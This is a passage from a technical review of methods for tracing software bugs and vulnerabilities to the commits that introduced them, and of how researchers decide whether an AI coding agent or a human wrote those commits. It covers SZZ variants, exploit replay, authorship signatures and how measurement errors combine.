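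Messages in the reference sets can also reveal which commit introduced the bug. Researchers remove that commit's ID before testing, but Kondo and colleagues found other clues in 32 of the 79 messages, such as the commit's date, its author or a description of what it added. They removed these clues before running their own test. Studies that removed only the IDs and tags may report higher scores than their methods would get on ordinary fixes, where the developer often doesn't know which commit introduced the bug.

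Scores are also lower outside Linux, especially on the Apache projects, where even Simple-SZZ-Agent reached only 0.65. Apache fixes tend to be larger and average 1.46 bug-introducing commits each, compared with 1.04 in Linux, so an agent that names only one commit per fix will miss some. All of these tests used C, C++ or Java, so they don't show how well agents trace bugs in Python or JavaScript.

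### When the reference answer is doubtful

As agents improve, mistakes in the reference sets account for more of their apparent errors. Claude Code disagreed with the reference answer in at least one run for 22 of the 79 Java fixes. Kondo and colleagues investigated all 22 and concluded that the agent was wrong in six, the reference was wrong in seven, and the answer was ambiguous or incomplete in nine. In one case, the reference commit had changed only the iOS version of an app, but the bug was in the Android version.

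After correcting four labels and removing the 12 fixes that had no single clear answer, they calculated an F1 of 0.94 for Claude Code. That probably overstates how well it would do in ordinary use. Claude Code had lost points on all 12 of the fixes they removed. Where it had agreed with the reference, they checked the labeled commit against the fix but did not examine other commits, so they may have missed ambiguous cases. Simple-SZZ-Agent's F1 also rose on the corrected set, from 0.70 to 0.83.

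In four of the ambiguous cases, one commit contained a hidden flaw and a later one made it cause a failure. Suppose a human wrote a function in 2023 that can't handle empty values, and in 2026 a coding agent started passing it empty values. The bug counts against the human if a study blames the commit with the original flaw, and against the agent if it blames the commit after which the program first failed. AgentSZZ's instructions are to blame the commit with the original flaw. Because human code is usually older, that rule will tend to favor coding agents, so a study should state which rule it uses.

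*SZZBench* (2026) avoids some of this doubt by using constructed Git histories with explicit correct answers to find faults in SZZ programs. Such tests can show exactly where a program fails, but they don't measure how often the same situation occurs in real projects.

### Could a model favor agents or humans?

A language model that traces bugs might treat code written by models differently from code written by people. None of the five papers on tracing methods discussed here reports accuracy separately for agent and human commits, so their F1 scores can't show whether this happens.

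Commit messages are one possible source of bias. Kondo and colleagues found that Claude Code often began by reading a list of one-line commit descriptions. If coding agents describe their changes more fully than humans do, a tracer could find their bugs more easily, but it could also come across their harmless commits more often and wrongly select some of them.

Author names may also affect which commit a tracer selects. For example, a tracer running on Claude could be more or less likely to select a commit that lists Claude as co-author. Researchers could test for this by tracing the same bugs twice, once with the real names and once with the names swapped between agent and human commits. If the tracer chose different commits more often than it does between two runs with the same names, the names would be affecting its choices.

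The same question arises when models only check SZZ's results. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), a panel of model judges reviewed 262 SZZ traces for which a maintainer had stated the true origin. SZZ had been wrong in 90 of them. The panel rejected 77 of the wrong traces and 18 of the 172 correct ones, which reduced the share of wrong traces from 34% to 8%. But if most of the 18 rejected correct traces had led to agent commits, the remaining traces would undercount agents' bugs.

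## Tracing vulnerabilities and testing the result by running an exploit

To show which released versions contain a vulnerability, a trace has to reach the first commit that made the code vulnerable, called the vulnerability-introducing commit. If it stops at a later commit, people running older vulnerable versions will think they are safe. One advantage of working with vulnerabilities is that researchers can sometimes run the exploit on old versions to see where it starts to work.

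### Old flaws and missing checks

*VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in pac4j, a Java security library. In August 2016 a commit added code that accepted unsigned identity tokens, so the program did not verify who had issued them. Another commit moved this code to a new file in November 2018, and a fix followed in December 2021. The tracing methods V-SZZ and LLM4SZZ both identified the 2018 commit as the source of the flaw. A list of affected versions based on that result would have left out two years of vulnerable releases.

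Many security fixes are also ghost commits, because they only add a missing check. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, collected 1,542 security patches from nine C and C++ projects, and 21.3% of them only added lines. In the Linux kernel the share was 24%, compared with 17.5% in Lyu and colleagues' much larger set of ordinary Linux bug fixes. The share varies a lot by project. In the network tool tcpdump, one of 101 security fixes only added lines.

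### The latest commit or the earliest

*V-SZZ* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adapts SZZ to vulnerabilities by tracing each line that the fix deleted back to its earliest version. It runs blame on the line, then checks whether the version before the blamed commit contained a similar line. If it did, V-SZZ runs blame again from there, and continues as long as the similarity is at least 0.75. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one line into the other.

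Suppose that visitors can download their tickets from the museum's website. Ana writes the line that opens the ticket file but doesn't check the file name. An attacker can enter `../customers.csv` and download the customer list from the folder above. An agent later edits the line so that it can also open PDF tickets, and Dana repairs the flaw with `basename`, which strips any folder from the name:

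```
Ana      3 Mar    return open("tickets/" + filename)
Agent    2 Jun    return open("tickets/" + filename, "rb")
Dana    22 Jun    return open("tickets/" + basename(filename), "rb")
```

The original SZZ returns the agent's commit because it was the last to change the line. V-SZZ calculates that Ana's version is 85% similar to the agent's (6 of 40 characters differ), so it traces the line further back and correctly returns Ana's commit.

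Now suppose that Ana had written the safe version and the agent removed `basename` because it looked redundant:

```
Ana      3 Mar    return open("tickets/" + basename(filename))
Agent    2 Jun    return open("tickets/" + filename)
Dana    22 Jun    return open("tickets/" + basename(filename))
```

These two versions are 77% similar, so V-SZZ again skips the agent's commit and returns Ana's. This time that is wrong, and the original SZZ is right. Neither method checks whether the code was vulnerable at the commit it returns. When agents edit older human code, the latest-commit rule will tend to attribute humans' flaws to agents, and the earliest-commit rule will tend to attribute agents' flaws to humans.

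V-SZZ can also stop too early if somebody has rewritten the line. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Apache Syncope, which manages user accounts. Syncope had a list of fields that nobody was allowed to search by, but the list left out users' security answers, so an attacker could recover them through repeated searches. V-SZZ stopped at a commit that expanded the list from two fields to five, because this changed the line too much. The security answers had been missing since the first version of the list.

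Chen and colleagues examined 100 vulnerabilities in detail and found that 30 required more than one step back through the commit history. V-SZZ went back too far in 16 of the 100 cases and not far enough in 12.

### Newer methods and their accuracy

The methods that followed V-SZZ try to identify what made the code vulnerable. Wu, Zhao and colleagues introduced one of them, CommitShield, in *COMMITSHIELD* (2025). For each earlier commit to the repaired file, it gives a language model that commit and the fix, and the model judges whether the commit caused the flaw. If the model finds that no commit caused it, CommitShield returns the newest of these commits, as R-SZZ does.

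Cao and colleagues' MAS-SZZ uses several language-model agents to summarize the flaw's cause, pick the faulty line and trace that line back through its history. At each step an agent judges whether the flaw was already present, and the search ends when it reaches a version without the flaw. When Cao and colleagues replaced this judgement with the earliest-commit rule, F1 on C and C++ flaws fell from 0.74 to 0.48.

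*LLMBisect* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) collects candidate commits that changed the repaired functions, changed the lines most relevant to the flaw, or are connected to code mentioned in the fix's commit message. A language model then compares the candidates side by side, and the program makes the final choice by majority vote over several runs.

*Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents D-SZZ, which uses no language model. D-SZZ is designed to find the variable that a fix checks or corrects, then find a nearby statement in the old code that uses the same variable and trace it back much as V-SZZ would. This works even if the fix only adds lines. One fix in the text editor Vim added a check for two missing values, and D-SZZ found the right commit by tracing the line that used them.

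The table compares each method with V-SZZ on the same flaws. The scores are F1, except for the 200 Linux flaws, where the score is the share of flaws traced to the right commit.

| Test set | Tested by | V-SZZ | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-SZZ's own set, 100 C/C++ flaws | Cao and colleagues | 0.71 | MAS-SZZ: 0.74 |
| V-SZZ's own set, 69 Java flaws | Cao and colleagues | 0.55 | MAS-SZZ: 0.58 |
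| Another set of 100 Java cases | Cao and colleagues | 0.19 | MAS-SZZ: 0.38 |
| V-SZZ's own set after cleaning, 284 cases | Wu and colleagues | 0.63 | CommitShield: 0.78 |
| 200 Linux flaws | Zhang and colleagues | 0.51 | LLMBisect: 0.91 |
| 557 recent C/C++ flaws | Qi and colleagues | 0.35 | D-SZZ: 0.41 |
| 101 tcpdump flaws | Qi and colleagues | 0.40 | D-SZZ: 0.52 |
| 125 Vim flaws | Qi and colleagues | 0.67 | D-SZZ: 0.76 |

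V-SZZ's score depends mostly on the test set. Bao and colleagues originally reported 0.74 for C and C++ and 0.63 for Java, but they had included only fixes that deleted one to five lines. On Lu and colleagues' set, where fixes average 39 changed lines, V-SZZ scored 0.33 on the 40 flaws it could process, and LLM4SZZ scored 0.40 on all 100. When Cao and colleagues tested both V-SZZ and the original SZZ on V-SZZ's own set, the original scored 0.68 for C and C++, slightly below V-SZZ, and 0.57 for Java, slightly above it.

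LLMBisect's 91% is the highest figure in the table, but it may not carry over to other projects. When Qi and colleagues ran the program again, it scored 0.66 on Linux, 0.49 on tcpdump, 0.37 on the recent flaws and 0.31 on Vim. The original model, OpenAI's o1, was no longer available, so they used the smaller GPT-5-mini. The drop on Linux must be due to the new model or a different sample of flaws. Outside Linux, the program also had less text to work from, since some fixes had messages as short as "Fixed #2581". For the original test, Zhang and colleagues chose only Linux fixes with a "Fixes:" tag. They removed the tags before testing, but acknowledge that such fixes may have unusually detailed messages.

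D-SZZ found most of the commits that introduced the recent C and C++ flaws (recall 0.73), but about seven in ten of the commits it identified were wrong (precision 0.29). That error rate may be acceptable for collecting examples of vulnerable code, but it is far too high for deciding whether an agent or a human was at fault. None of these comparisons includes the general-purpose tracing agents that did well on ordinary Linux bugs.

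The reference answers are also less certain than the scores suggest. In Lu and colleagues' set, a person and a language-model agent independently named the same commit for only 71 of the 100 flaws, and a second person settled the other 29.

### A right version from a wrong commit

Most users don't care which commit introduced a flaw as long as they know which versions to avoid. Chen and colleagues tested how well 12 tools identified affected versions, using 1,128 vulnerabilities for which people had worked out the answer by hand. Six of the tools traced commits, and the other six searched old versions for code that resembled the flaw.

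No single tool listed exactly the right versions for even half of the vulnerabilities. VCCFinder did best, at 44.9%, and it missed at least one affected version in 31% of cases. V-SZZ was right for 41.5%, and TC-SZZ, which always followed lines back to their first version, for only 17.3%. Combining five tools by vote raised the best result to 55.0%.

Scores are much higher when a tool gets credit for each version separately. Measured this way, VCCFinder's F1 was 0.78. Using a similar measure, Bao and colleagues reported 0.93 and 0.95 for V-SZZ on their two datasets. These scores are weak evidence that a tool found the right author, because one release can contain hundreds of commits. In one Vim case, D-SZZ stopped at a refactoring commit made two days after the one that introduced the vulnerability. Both commits went into the same release, so the list of affected versions was still correct.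 If a human had written the first commit and an agent the second, D-SZZ's result would have wrongly attributed the vulnerability to the agent.

Public records can't settle such cases either. Qi and colleagues compared their hand-labeled origins with the affected versions listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. In 85% of the records, the list included versions from before the flaw was introduced. They suggest that analysts who know only when a flaw was repaired tend to mark every earlier version as vulnerable. The database's maintainers accepted all 16 corrections that the researchers submitted.

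### Replaying the attack

Exploit replay tests a suspected commit by running the same attack input on the program before and after that commit. It requires testing far fewer old versions than bisecting does, because tracing has already identified a commit to check.

In the first version of the museum's download flaw, entering `../customers.csv` already works before the agent's commit, so the agent didn't introduce the flaw. In the second version, the attack fails before the agent's commit and works after it, so that commit introduced the flaw. Replay gets both cases right, while the latest-commit and earliest-commit rules each get one wrong.

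Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, used replay to build SecPRBench, a test of whether AI reviewers notice vulnerabilities in proposed changes. It has 265 cases from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. A language-model agent first traced each flaw to a suspected commit. The researchers' program then built three versions of the code and ran the attack on each:

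1. Just before the suspected commit, the failure had to be absent.
2. With the suspected commit, the failure had to be present.
3. With the suspected commit and the later repair, the failure had to be absent again.

The third run helps confirm that the attack triggers the flaw in question. If the failure continues after the repair, either the repair doesn't work or the attack exploits something else.

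For memory errors, Yang and colleagues used a sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. They required its report to match the known cause of the flaw, because a crash alone could have had another cause. For some logic errors, they checked the program's behavior instead. They did not count failed builds, timeouts or unrelated crashes as evidence. If no public attack input existed, they generated one with an AI tool.

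Of the 265 cases, 217 (82%) passed these mechanical checks, nearly all of which involved replay, and 48 needed human judgement. Yang and colleagues kept these 265 from 768 candidates and don't report how many of the others had a wrong trace, so 82% can't be taken as the share of flaws that the agent traced correctly.

### Flaws that replay can't test

The share of cases that needed a person varied from one in 29 for OpenSSL to nine in 27 for Firefox. Several kinds of flaw cause trouble:

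- **Races.** In a race, the result depends on which of two operations happens first. One Firefox commit let one part of the browser change language settings while another might be reading them. A test run used the relevant code without any error, and people had to identify the missing coordination by reading the source.
- **Hidden memory errors.** The font library FreeType accessed a point outside the correct area, but an old version had reserved more memory than it needed. The sanitizer therefore reported nothing, although a debugger showed the error.
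- **Old versions.** Some old code no longer builds, or needs a platform that researchers can't fully recreate.
- **Logic errors.** A program that shows private data to the wrong person may not crash. Somebody has to define the correct behavior before a program can test for it.

Incomplete repairs are a different problem because the attack works both before and after the commit. In one SQLite case, a fix for the code that reads zip files added a check that allowed for a 30-byte header instead of a 46-byte one. Yang and colleagues kept seven such commits because a good reviewer should notice that the repair is incomplete. A study of who introduces vulnerabilities should exclude these commits because the flaw already existed.

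The biggest obstacle is often the lack of an exploit to run. According to Zhang and colleagues, most Linux vulnerabilities have no public exploit, and an existing one may fail on another version because of small differences. The tool SymBisect avoids some of these failures by working out mathematically which paths through the program could trigger the flaw, but it still needs an exploit to guide it and supports only two kinds of memory error. On SymBisect's own test set of 32 bugs, it found the right commit for 24, while LLMBisect found it for 29.

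A study that counts only flaws confirmed by replaying an exploit will mostly count those that cause a clear, repeatable failure. If agents introduce relatively more logic errors or race conditions than humans do, such a study would make agents look safer than they are.

### When replay points to the wrong commit, or to only one of two

An attack may fail on an old version for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Suppose the agent in the first museum example had also renamed the field in the web address from `file` to `filename`. An attack written for the new address would fail on the version before the agent's commit, which doesn't recognize `filename`, and succeed on the version after it. A researcher relying on replay would then blame the agent for Ana's flaw. Yang and colleagues used the same input and command in all three runs, which makes the results comparable but doesn't by itself rule out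 this mistake. When an attack fails on the older version, researchers should also try adapting it to that version.

Running an exploit on neighboring versions also can't show that a flaw was new to the project. Developers may have introduced the flaw years earlier and fixed it before a later commit brought it back. Whether that commit should count as the origin depends on what the study is meant to measure.

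Some flaws take two commits to create. Zhang and colleagues describe one in Linux's temperature-control code. An early commit cleared a variable when setup failed, which did no harm at the time. A later commit added a line that used the cleared variable, which could crash the kernel. The fix deleted the early commit's line, so V-SZZ returned the early commit. Zhang and colleagues blame the later one because their rule is to choose the final commit that makes a bug possible to trigger.

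Replaying the exploit would give the same answer as their rule, since no attack can work until the last necessary commit is in place. But that doesn't make the later commit more at fault, because the crash needed both. A study could record both commits and report how its totals change when it counts the earlier one, the later one or both. Most reference sets don't allow this. Lu and colleagues, for example, list only one commit per flaw, though they acknowledge that some flaws may have several.

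### How old vulnerabilities are when someone repairs them

Published estimates of a vulnerability's age are usually several years. GitHub's security report *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, and took another 4.4 weeks to fix. GitHub warns that its method probably overstates the time, because the commit that introduced a flaw is often much closer to the fix than the method assumes. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured from the first vulnerable release to the first repaired one and found averages of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the collection of software packages. Qi and colleagues found that records in the National Vulnerability Database listed too many old versions. If the records behind these averages did the same, the averages would also be too high.

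Tracing a vulnerability still leaves uncertainty about when it was introduced. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) used SZZ to calculate minimum and maximum ages for flaws in Android, depending on which deleted lines it traced. Some maximum ages exceeded 6,000 days, or 16 years, longer than Android had existed. Android does include older code, such as the Linux kernel, but a line's age is still a poor guide to when the flaw appeared. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) therefore estimates lifetimes without relying on an exact origin for each flaw.

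Even if vulnerabilities last closer to two years than four before projects fix them, many of those fixed in 2026 date from before coding agents were in common use. When a trace ends at an agent's commit, a researcher should therefore check whether the exploit already worked on the version just before that commit.

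## Deciding whether an agent wrote the commit

After tracing a bug to a commit, the researcher still has to find out who wrote the commit. Git stores whatever name and email address the author's computer supplies, without verifying them, and anyone can type a co-author line into a commit message. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats authorship signatures as declarations, not proof. Many agents leave no signature, and some signatures appear on commits that no agent worked on.

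### Agent accounts and service addresses

The most reliable signature is the agent's own author account, such as Devin's `devin-ai-integration[bot]`. An author address belonging to the agent's maker, such as Anthropic's `noreply@anthropic.com`, is almost as reliable. Someone could copy either into their Git settings, but nobody has one by coincidence, whereas a person might just be named Claude.

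Khosravani and Mockus looked for such accounts and addresses in World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They checked 184 of the matches by hand, and all were genuine.

Identifying agents by email address misses those that commit under the developer's name. In the archive's October 2025 snapshot, searching for the Anthropic address found 28,154 commits by Claude Code, only 3.3% of the 850,157 found when signatures in commit messages were included. For OpenAI's agent Codex, Khosravani and Mockus tried a likely address and found nothing, because Codex has no central account.

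### Co-author lines

Most of the other Claude Code commits had a message line naming Claude as co-author or describing the commit as generated with Claude Code. Searching messages for this text would have found over 99% of the 850,157 commits without using the address.

Users can keep co-author lines out of their commits. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that users and administrators can turn off the line the agent Cursor adds. A developer can also delete the line before committing. A study based on co-author lines therefore measures only the agent use that developers left visible.

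False matches come mostly from people who share a name with an agent. Segal and colleagues searched for agent signatures in the commits, mostly fixes, that GitHub's security advisories cite. They discarded 29 of the 498 advisories they found because the match was one of two human contributors called Devin. One of the two accounted for 28 of these errors, so a single busy contributor can distort a small study. Khosravani and Mockus had the same problem with authors called Claude. Only four of the 16 such commits they checked came from the agent.

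The number of commits found also depends on the exact search pattern. Khosravani and Mockus first searched for commits by the agent Replit with an incomplete pattern, which matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. The corrected pattern matched 312,705. A broad search for "codex" matched too much, including projects and data fields that only had the word in their names.

### Branch names and pull-request text

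Some agents put their name in the names of the branches they create, for example `codex/member-discount`. This can identify agents that don't sign their commits, but Git doesn't store the branch name in each commit, so a researcher has to look it up in the pull request. A person may also have added commits to the branch, so its name doesn't establish who wrote each one.

The text of a pull request is weaker evidence, because people mention AI tools for many reasons. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, searched GitHub for commits, pull requests and issues that mentioned ChatGPT or Copilot. They kept only those with phrases that suggested the tool had been used, such as "ChatGPT to generate", then read a sample. Only 343 of 728 ChatGPT matches and 281 of 933 Copilot matches described real use of the tool. Many false matches came from projects building ChatGPT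 or Copilot into their own product.

Even a genuine mention of an AI tool may be unrelated to the code. Tufano and colleagues set aside 21,933 pull requests in which standard text showed that Copilot had generated the description. GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot also suggests commit messages for files that people edit on its website. If Ben changed the museum's age limit there and accepted the suggestion, the commit message would be AI-written even though Ben wrote the bug himself.

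### Records kept line by line

These signatures apply to a commit or a pull request, but the researcher needs to know who wrote the faulty line. A few tools now record that as the work happens. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, has the agent mark the lines it wrote after it finishes each edit. The extension records any lines the developer changes between the agent's turns as human. When the developer commits, the extension attaches a note listing which lines came from which session.

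These notes can survive a squash merge, because Git AI combines the notes from the original commits. Its developers list some gaps, including files moved with `git mv`. It also works only on computers where somebody has installed it, so it can't label commits made before then. Code that a developer pasted from a chatbot would presumably count as human-written.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording whether code was written by a person or an AI. It labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The draft leaves open how tools should handle rebases and merges, which are among the operations most likely to separate a line from its record.

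A line-level record is the best evidence of who wrote a piece of text, but it doesn't show who introduced the fault. Agent Trace starts with blame when it looks up a line, so any error in blame carries over to its result. In the museum example where an agent put spaces around the comparison signs, the record would probably list line 8 as the agent's, although Ben made the mistake.

### What the census could and couldn't check

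Khosravani and Mockus tested their census by labeling 495 matches by hand. They drew samples for each agent and method from the October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots, then used the full commit message and a link to the project to decide whether each match was genuine.

| Evidence | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 | Main gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account or address | 100% | 100% | 97% of the known Claude Code commits |
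| Text in the commit message | 75% | 91% | Agents that don't sign messages |
| Tool's name added to the author's name | 79% | 87% | Nearly all agents except Aider |
| Configuration file in the project | – | 92% | Can't show which commits an agent wrote |

The last row covers files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which contain instructions for an agent. The 92% is the share of files that were real agent configuration. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had at least one commit with a Claude signature. In the December 2024 snapshot, 28,909 projects had a configuration file for Cursor, but the census found no signed Cursor commits.

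The precision figures are rough because many of the samples contained only eight commits. They also depend on the signatures being accurate. If a program had added a false co-author line, the message would have looked genuine to the person labeling it.

The bigger limitation is that Khosravani and Mockus checked only commits that their methods had flagged. They could count the commits that one method missed but another found, but not those that every method missed. Their count of 850,157 agent commits is therefore a minimum, as is every other count that relies on signatures, including the one in Georgia Tech's tracker.

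Some agents can rarely be identified from commits. AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests, contains 814,522 from Codex, but the census found only 843 Codex commits. For Claude Code, AIDev contains only 5,137 pull requests, while the census found 850,157 commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the shortage of Codex commits to squash merges that erased the signatures. That is probably only part of the reason, since Codex has no account of its own and some pull requests are never merged. Codex will therefore dominate a study that finds agents through pull requests but barely appear in one that finds them through commits.

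Unsigned agent work also ends up in the human group. According to Horikawa and colleagues, 5.0% of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human contain explicit signs of an agent. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, which found that agents' code lasted much less time than humans' code, appears to have used the same 6,618 pull requests as its human group. The real share could be higher than 5.0%, because a search for explicit signs misses agent-written pull requests that have none.

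### When Visual Studio Code credited Copilot by default

In spring 2026, a change to Microsoft's popular code editor, Visual Studio Code, made it falsely credit Copilot as a co-author of human commits. In March, the editor had introduced a setting, `git.addAICoAuthor`, that could add "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to a commit message. Rudra (2026) reports in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* that Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, opened pull request 310226 to change the setting's default from `off` to `all`. Dmitriy Vasyura, a member of the editor's team, merged it on 16 April without a release note.

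With the `all` setting, the editor added the co-author line after any AI interaction, even accepting a single completion. Developers reported that the line also appeared when they had disabled the AI features. They couldn't see it while writing the commit message because the editor added it afterwards. One developer replaced Copilot's suggested message with their own and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

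Vasyura apologized for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. Pull request 313931 set the default back to `off` and corrected the faulty detection of Copilot use. Rudra expected the fix in version 1.119. That version came out on 6 May, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026).

The default setting varied during this period. When the news site heise tried version 1.118 for its article *WTF*, it found the setting at `chatAndAgent`, not `all`. A co-author line from those weeks could therefore mean that an agent wrote the code, that a person accepted a completion, or that nobody used AI. You can't tell which from the commit date, because people update their editors at different times.

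The false lines are hard to remove because editing an old message in Git changes the ID of that commit and every commit after it. Somebody at 3GPP, the organization that develops mobile phone standards, opened an issue to remove one, titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, but many projects will probably leave the lines in place.

Researchers can exclude commits with false Copilot co-author lines by counting only commits that list Copilot as the author, as Horikawa and colleagues did. But this also excludes any code Copilot wrote that a developer committed under their own name.

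### Commits with more than one author

Even an accurate signature doesn't show that the agent wrote everything in a commit. Suppose Dana corrects an agent's latest commit with `git commit --amend`, which replaces the commit instead of adding another. Git keeps the agent as the author and records Dana only as the committer. `git blame` shows the author, so a bug in Dana's correction would count against the agent.

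People often change agents' work before merging it. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of Claude Code's merged pull requests had undergone further changes, including bug fixes. If the project squashes such a pull request, one commit contains both the agent's code and the human's. Segal and colleagues explain that the co-author lines may not survive, depending on how the project writes the new commit message. Anyone relying on those lines would attribute all the commit's mistakes to the agent if they survive and to the human if they don't.

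In the census, Khosravani and Mockus judged that seven of the 146 genuine matches in commit messages (4.8%) were human commits that merely credited an agent. This is a weak estimate of how often an agent's signature appears on human work, because a commit message rarely shows how much of the code the human and the agent each wrote.

When an agent only moves a faulty line that a human wrote, the commit is correctly attributed to the agent, so better evidence of who wrote the commit can't fix the mistake of blaming the agent for the bug.

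### Detecting agents without signatures

If agents had a recognizable style, researchers could identify their unsigned commits. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier for complete pull requests that identified which of five agents had submitted each one, with an F1 of 0.97. But almost every pull request in that test came from a known agent, so the classifier didn't have to distinguish agents from humans.

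In October 2026 Horikawa and colleagues attempted that harder task on single commits. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects and used signatures to label the work of five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They then removed the signatures and trained programs to separate agent commits from human ones made in the same period. They tested each program only on projects that were not in its training data.

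The main test had 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them from agents. The best program, which learned from the words in the message and the diff, reached an AUC of 0.86. AUC is the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen agent commit as more agent-like than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the program had to label each commit, its recall was 0.50 and its precision 0.33. For every 10,000 commits, that means:

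- 590 came from agents, and the program found about 293 of them.
- It also flagged about 590 human commits.

Two out of three flagged commits were therefore counted as human-written, although the false-alarm rate was only about 6%. Some of them may have been unsigned agent work, in which case the true precision would be higher.

The program identified agent commits mostly by their long messages. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When the program was given only the code, its AUC fell to 0.72. A second program, which used measurements such as message length and change size, had an AUC of 0.79 for Claude Code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the AUC fell to 0.54. A developer could therefore make Claude Code's commits very hard to detect by asking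 it for short messages.

After seeing 16 examples, OpenAI's large language model gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.80 on a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, about the same as the program that learned from words.

Agents missing from the training data were harder still to detect. For Claude Code, the program that learned from words had an AUC of only 0.52. The program that used measurements ranked Claude Code's commits better, with an AUC of 0.70, but it found just 0.5% of them when its cutoff was chosen on other agents. It did better on unfamiliar commits from Cursor, Devin and Jules, with AUCs of about 0.9, though these agents had far fewer commits in the test.

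Accuracy also changed over time. A program trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The AUC was lowest when fewer Copilot messages contained standard text from its pull requests. A study that used this program to track Copilot could have reported a fall in Copilot use when only the wording of the messages had changed.

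These detectors can help a researcher choose which unsigned commits to investigate, but they aren't accurate enough to identify a bug's author. They could also bias a comparison of human and agent bug rates, because a detector that associates large changes with agents will wrongly flag large human commits, and large commits tend to contain more bugs.

### What counts as an agent

AI coding tools differ in how much they do on their own. An autonomous agent completes a task alone. Some developers steer an agent, approving or correcting its actions as it works. With light assistance, the developer writes most of the code and accepts a completion or a suggested commit message.

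The same program can work in more than one of these ways. GitHub (2026) describes three permission levels for agents in Visual Studio Code, called Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. With Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions and retries after errors until it completes the task. A co-author line gives the tool's name but not the permission level.

Suppose that 10% of commits by autonomous agents introduce a bug, compared with 6% of commits by steered agents and 4% of commits with light assistance. A researcher who looks only for the accounts of autonomous agents would report a bug rate of 10%. Another who uses co-author lines and collects 100 autonomous, 300 steered and 600 lightly assisted commits would report 5.2% (52 of 1,000). Both would call the result the bug rate of "agents", although the first sample contains only autonomous commits and the second contains mostly lightly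 assisted ones.

The choice of evidence can change which kind of work an agent appears to do most. In the census, Khosravani and Mockus compared Devin's pull requests with the commits it made directly. New features made up 45% of the pull requests but 21% of the commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples came from different projects, which may explain some of the gap. The census's figures on bugs and reverts come from commits, so they apply only to agents that sign their commits.

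### A labeling procedure with an "unknown" class

A researcher who has traced a bug to a commit could label its author as follows:

1. If the project squashed the pull request, find the original commits and identify the one that wrote the faulty line.
2. Check that this commit introduced the fault and did not just move or reformat the line. If the fault is older, trace it further back.
3. Choose a label from the table below, using the first row that applies.
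4. Record separately whether the agent was autonomous, steered or only assisting. Without a session log or similar evidence, record this as unknown too.

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
| A line-level record covers the faulty line | As recorded |
| A squashed commit includes work by an agent and a person, and the original commits are gone | Mixed |
| An agent's own account or address is the author | Agent |
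| The only signature is a Copilot co-author line from the weeks around the Visual Studio Code change | Unknown |
| A co-author line contains an agent's service address | Agent involved, share unknown |
| The only evidence is a name, branch, pull-request text, configuration file or detector score | Unknown until somebody has checked it |
| The commit dates from before 29 June 2021, when GitHub first previewed Copilot | Human |
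| A newer commit has no signature | Unknown |

The last row will cover most of the recent human commits, which makes it hard to assemble a human group for comparison. Many researchers label these commits human anyway. More careful researchers would report how much that assumption affects the result. If 100 traced bugs include 30 from agents, 20 from humans and 50 of unknown origin, agents introduced between 30% and 80% of them, provided that the traces and the other labels are right.

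To narrow that range, a researcher could ask developers about a random sample of the unknown commits, preferably soon after they made them. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling AI-generated code from their own even while they were still working on it. A researcher could also study projects that require contributors to disclose AI use and that automatically check each commit for a disclosure line. If those projects also ask contributors to state when they used no AI, a commit without an agent's signature need not count as unknown.

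## How the errors combine when agents are compared with humans

Mistakes in choosing fixes, tracing them and identifying authors all affect the final comparison, such as "agents introduce 1.3 times as many bugs as humans". *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which uses SZZ to compare the two groups, warns that tracing errors may affect the estimated bug rates of both, but this leaves open whether the errors make agents look better or worse than they are. That can be worked out with simple arithmetic, most of which epidemiologists have already developed because they use imperfect medical tests to compare groups of people. The rates in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

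### Equal errors shrink a real difference

Suppose that 5% of human commits and 10% of agent commits introduce a bug. A tracing method has a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03 for both groups. The share of commits it names in each group is:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

This gives an observed rate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% = 5.85% for humans and 0.6 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 8.7% for agents. Agents are twice as likely to introduce a bug, but the observed ratio is only about 1.5.

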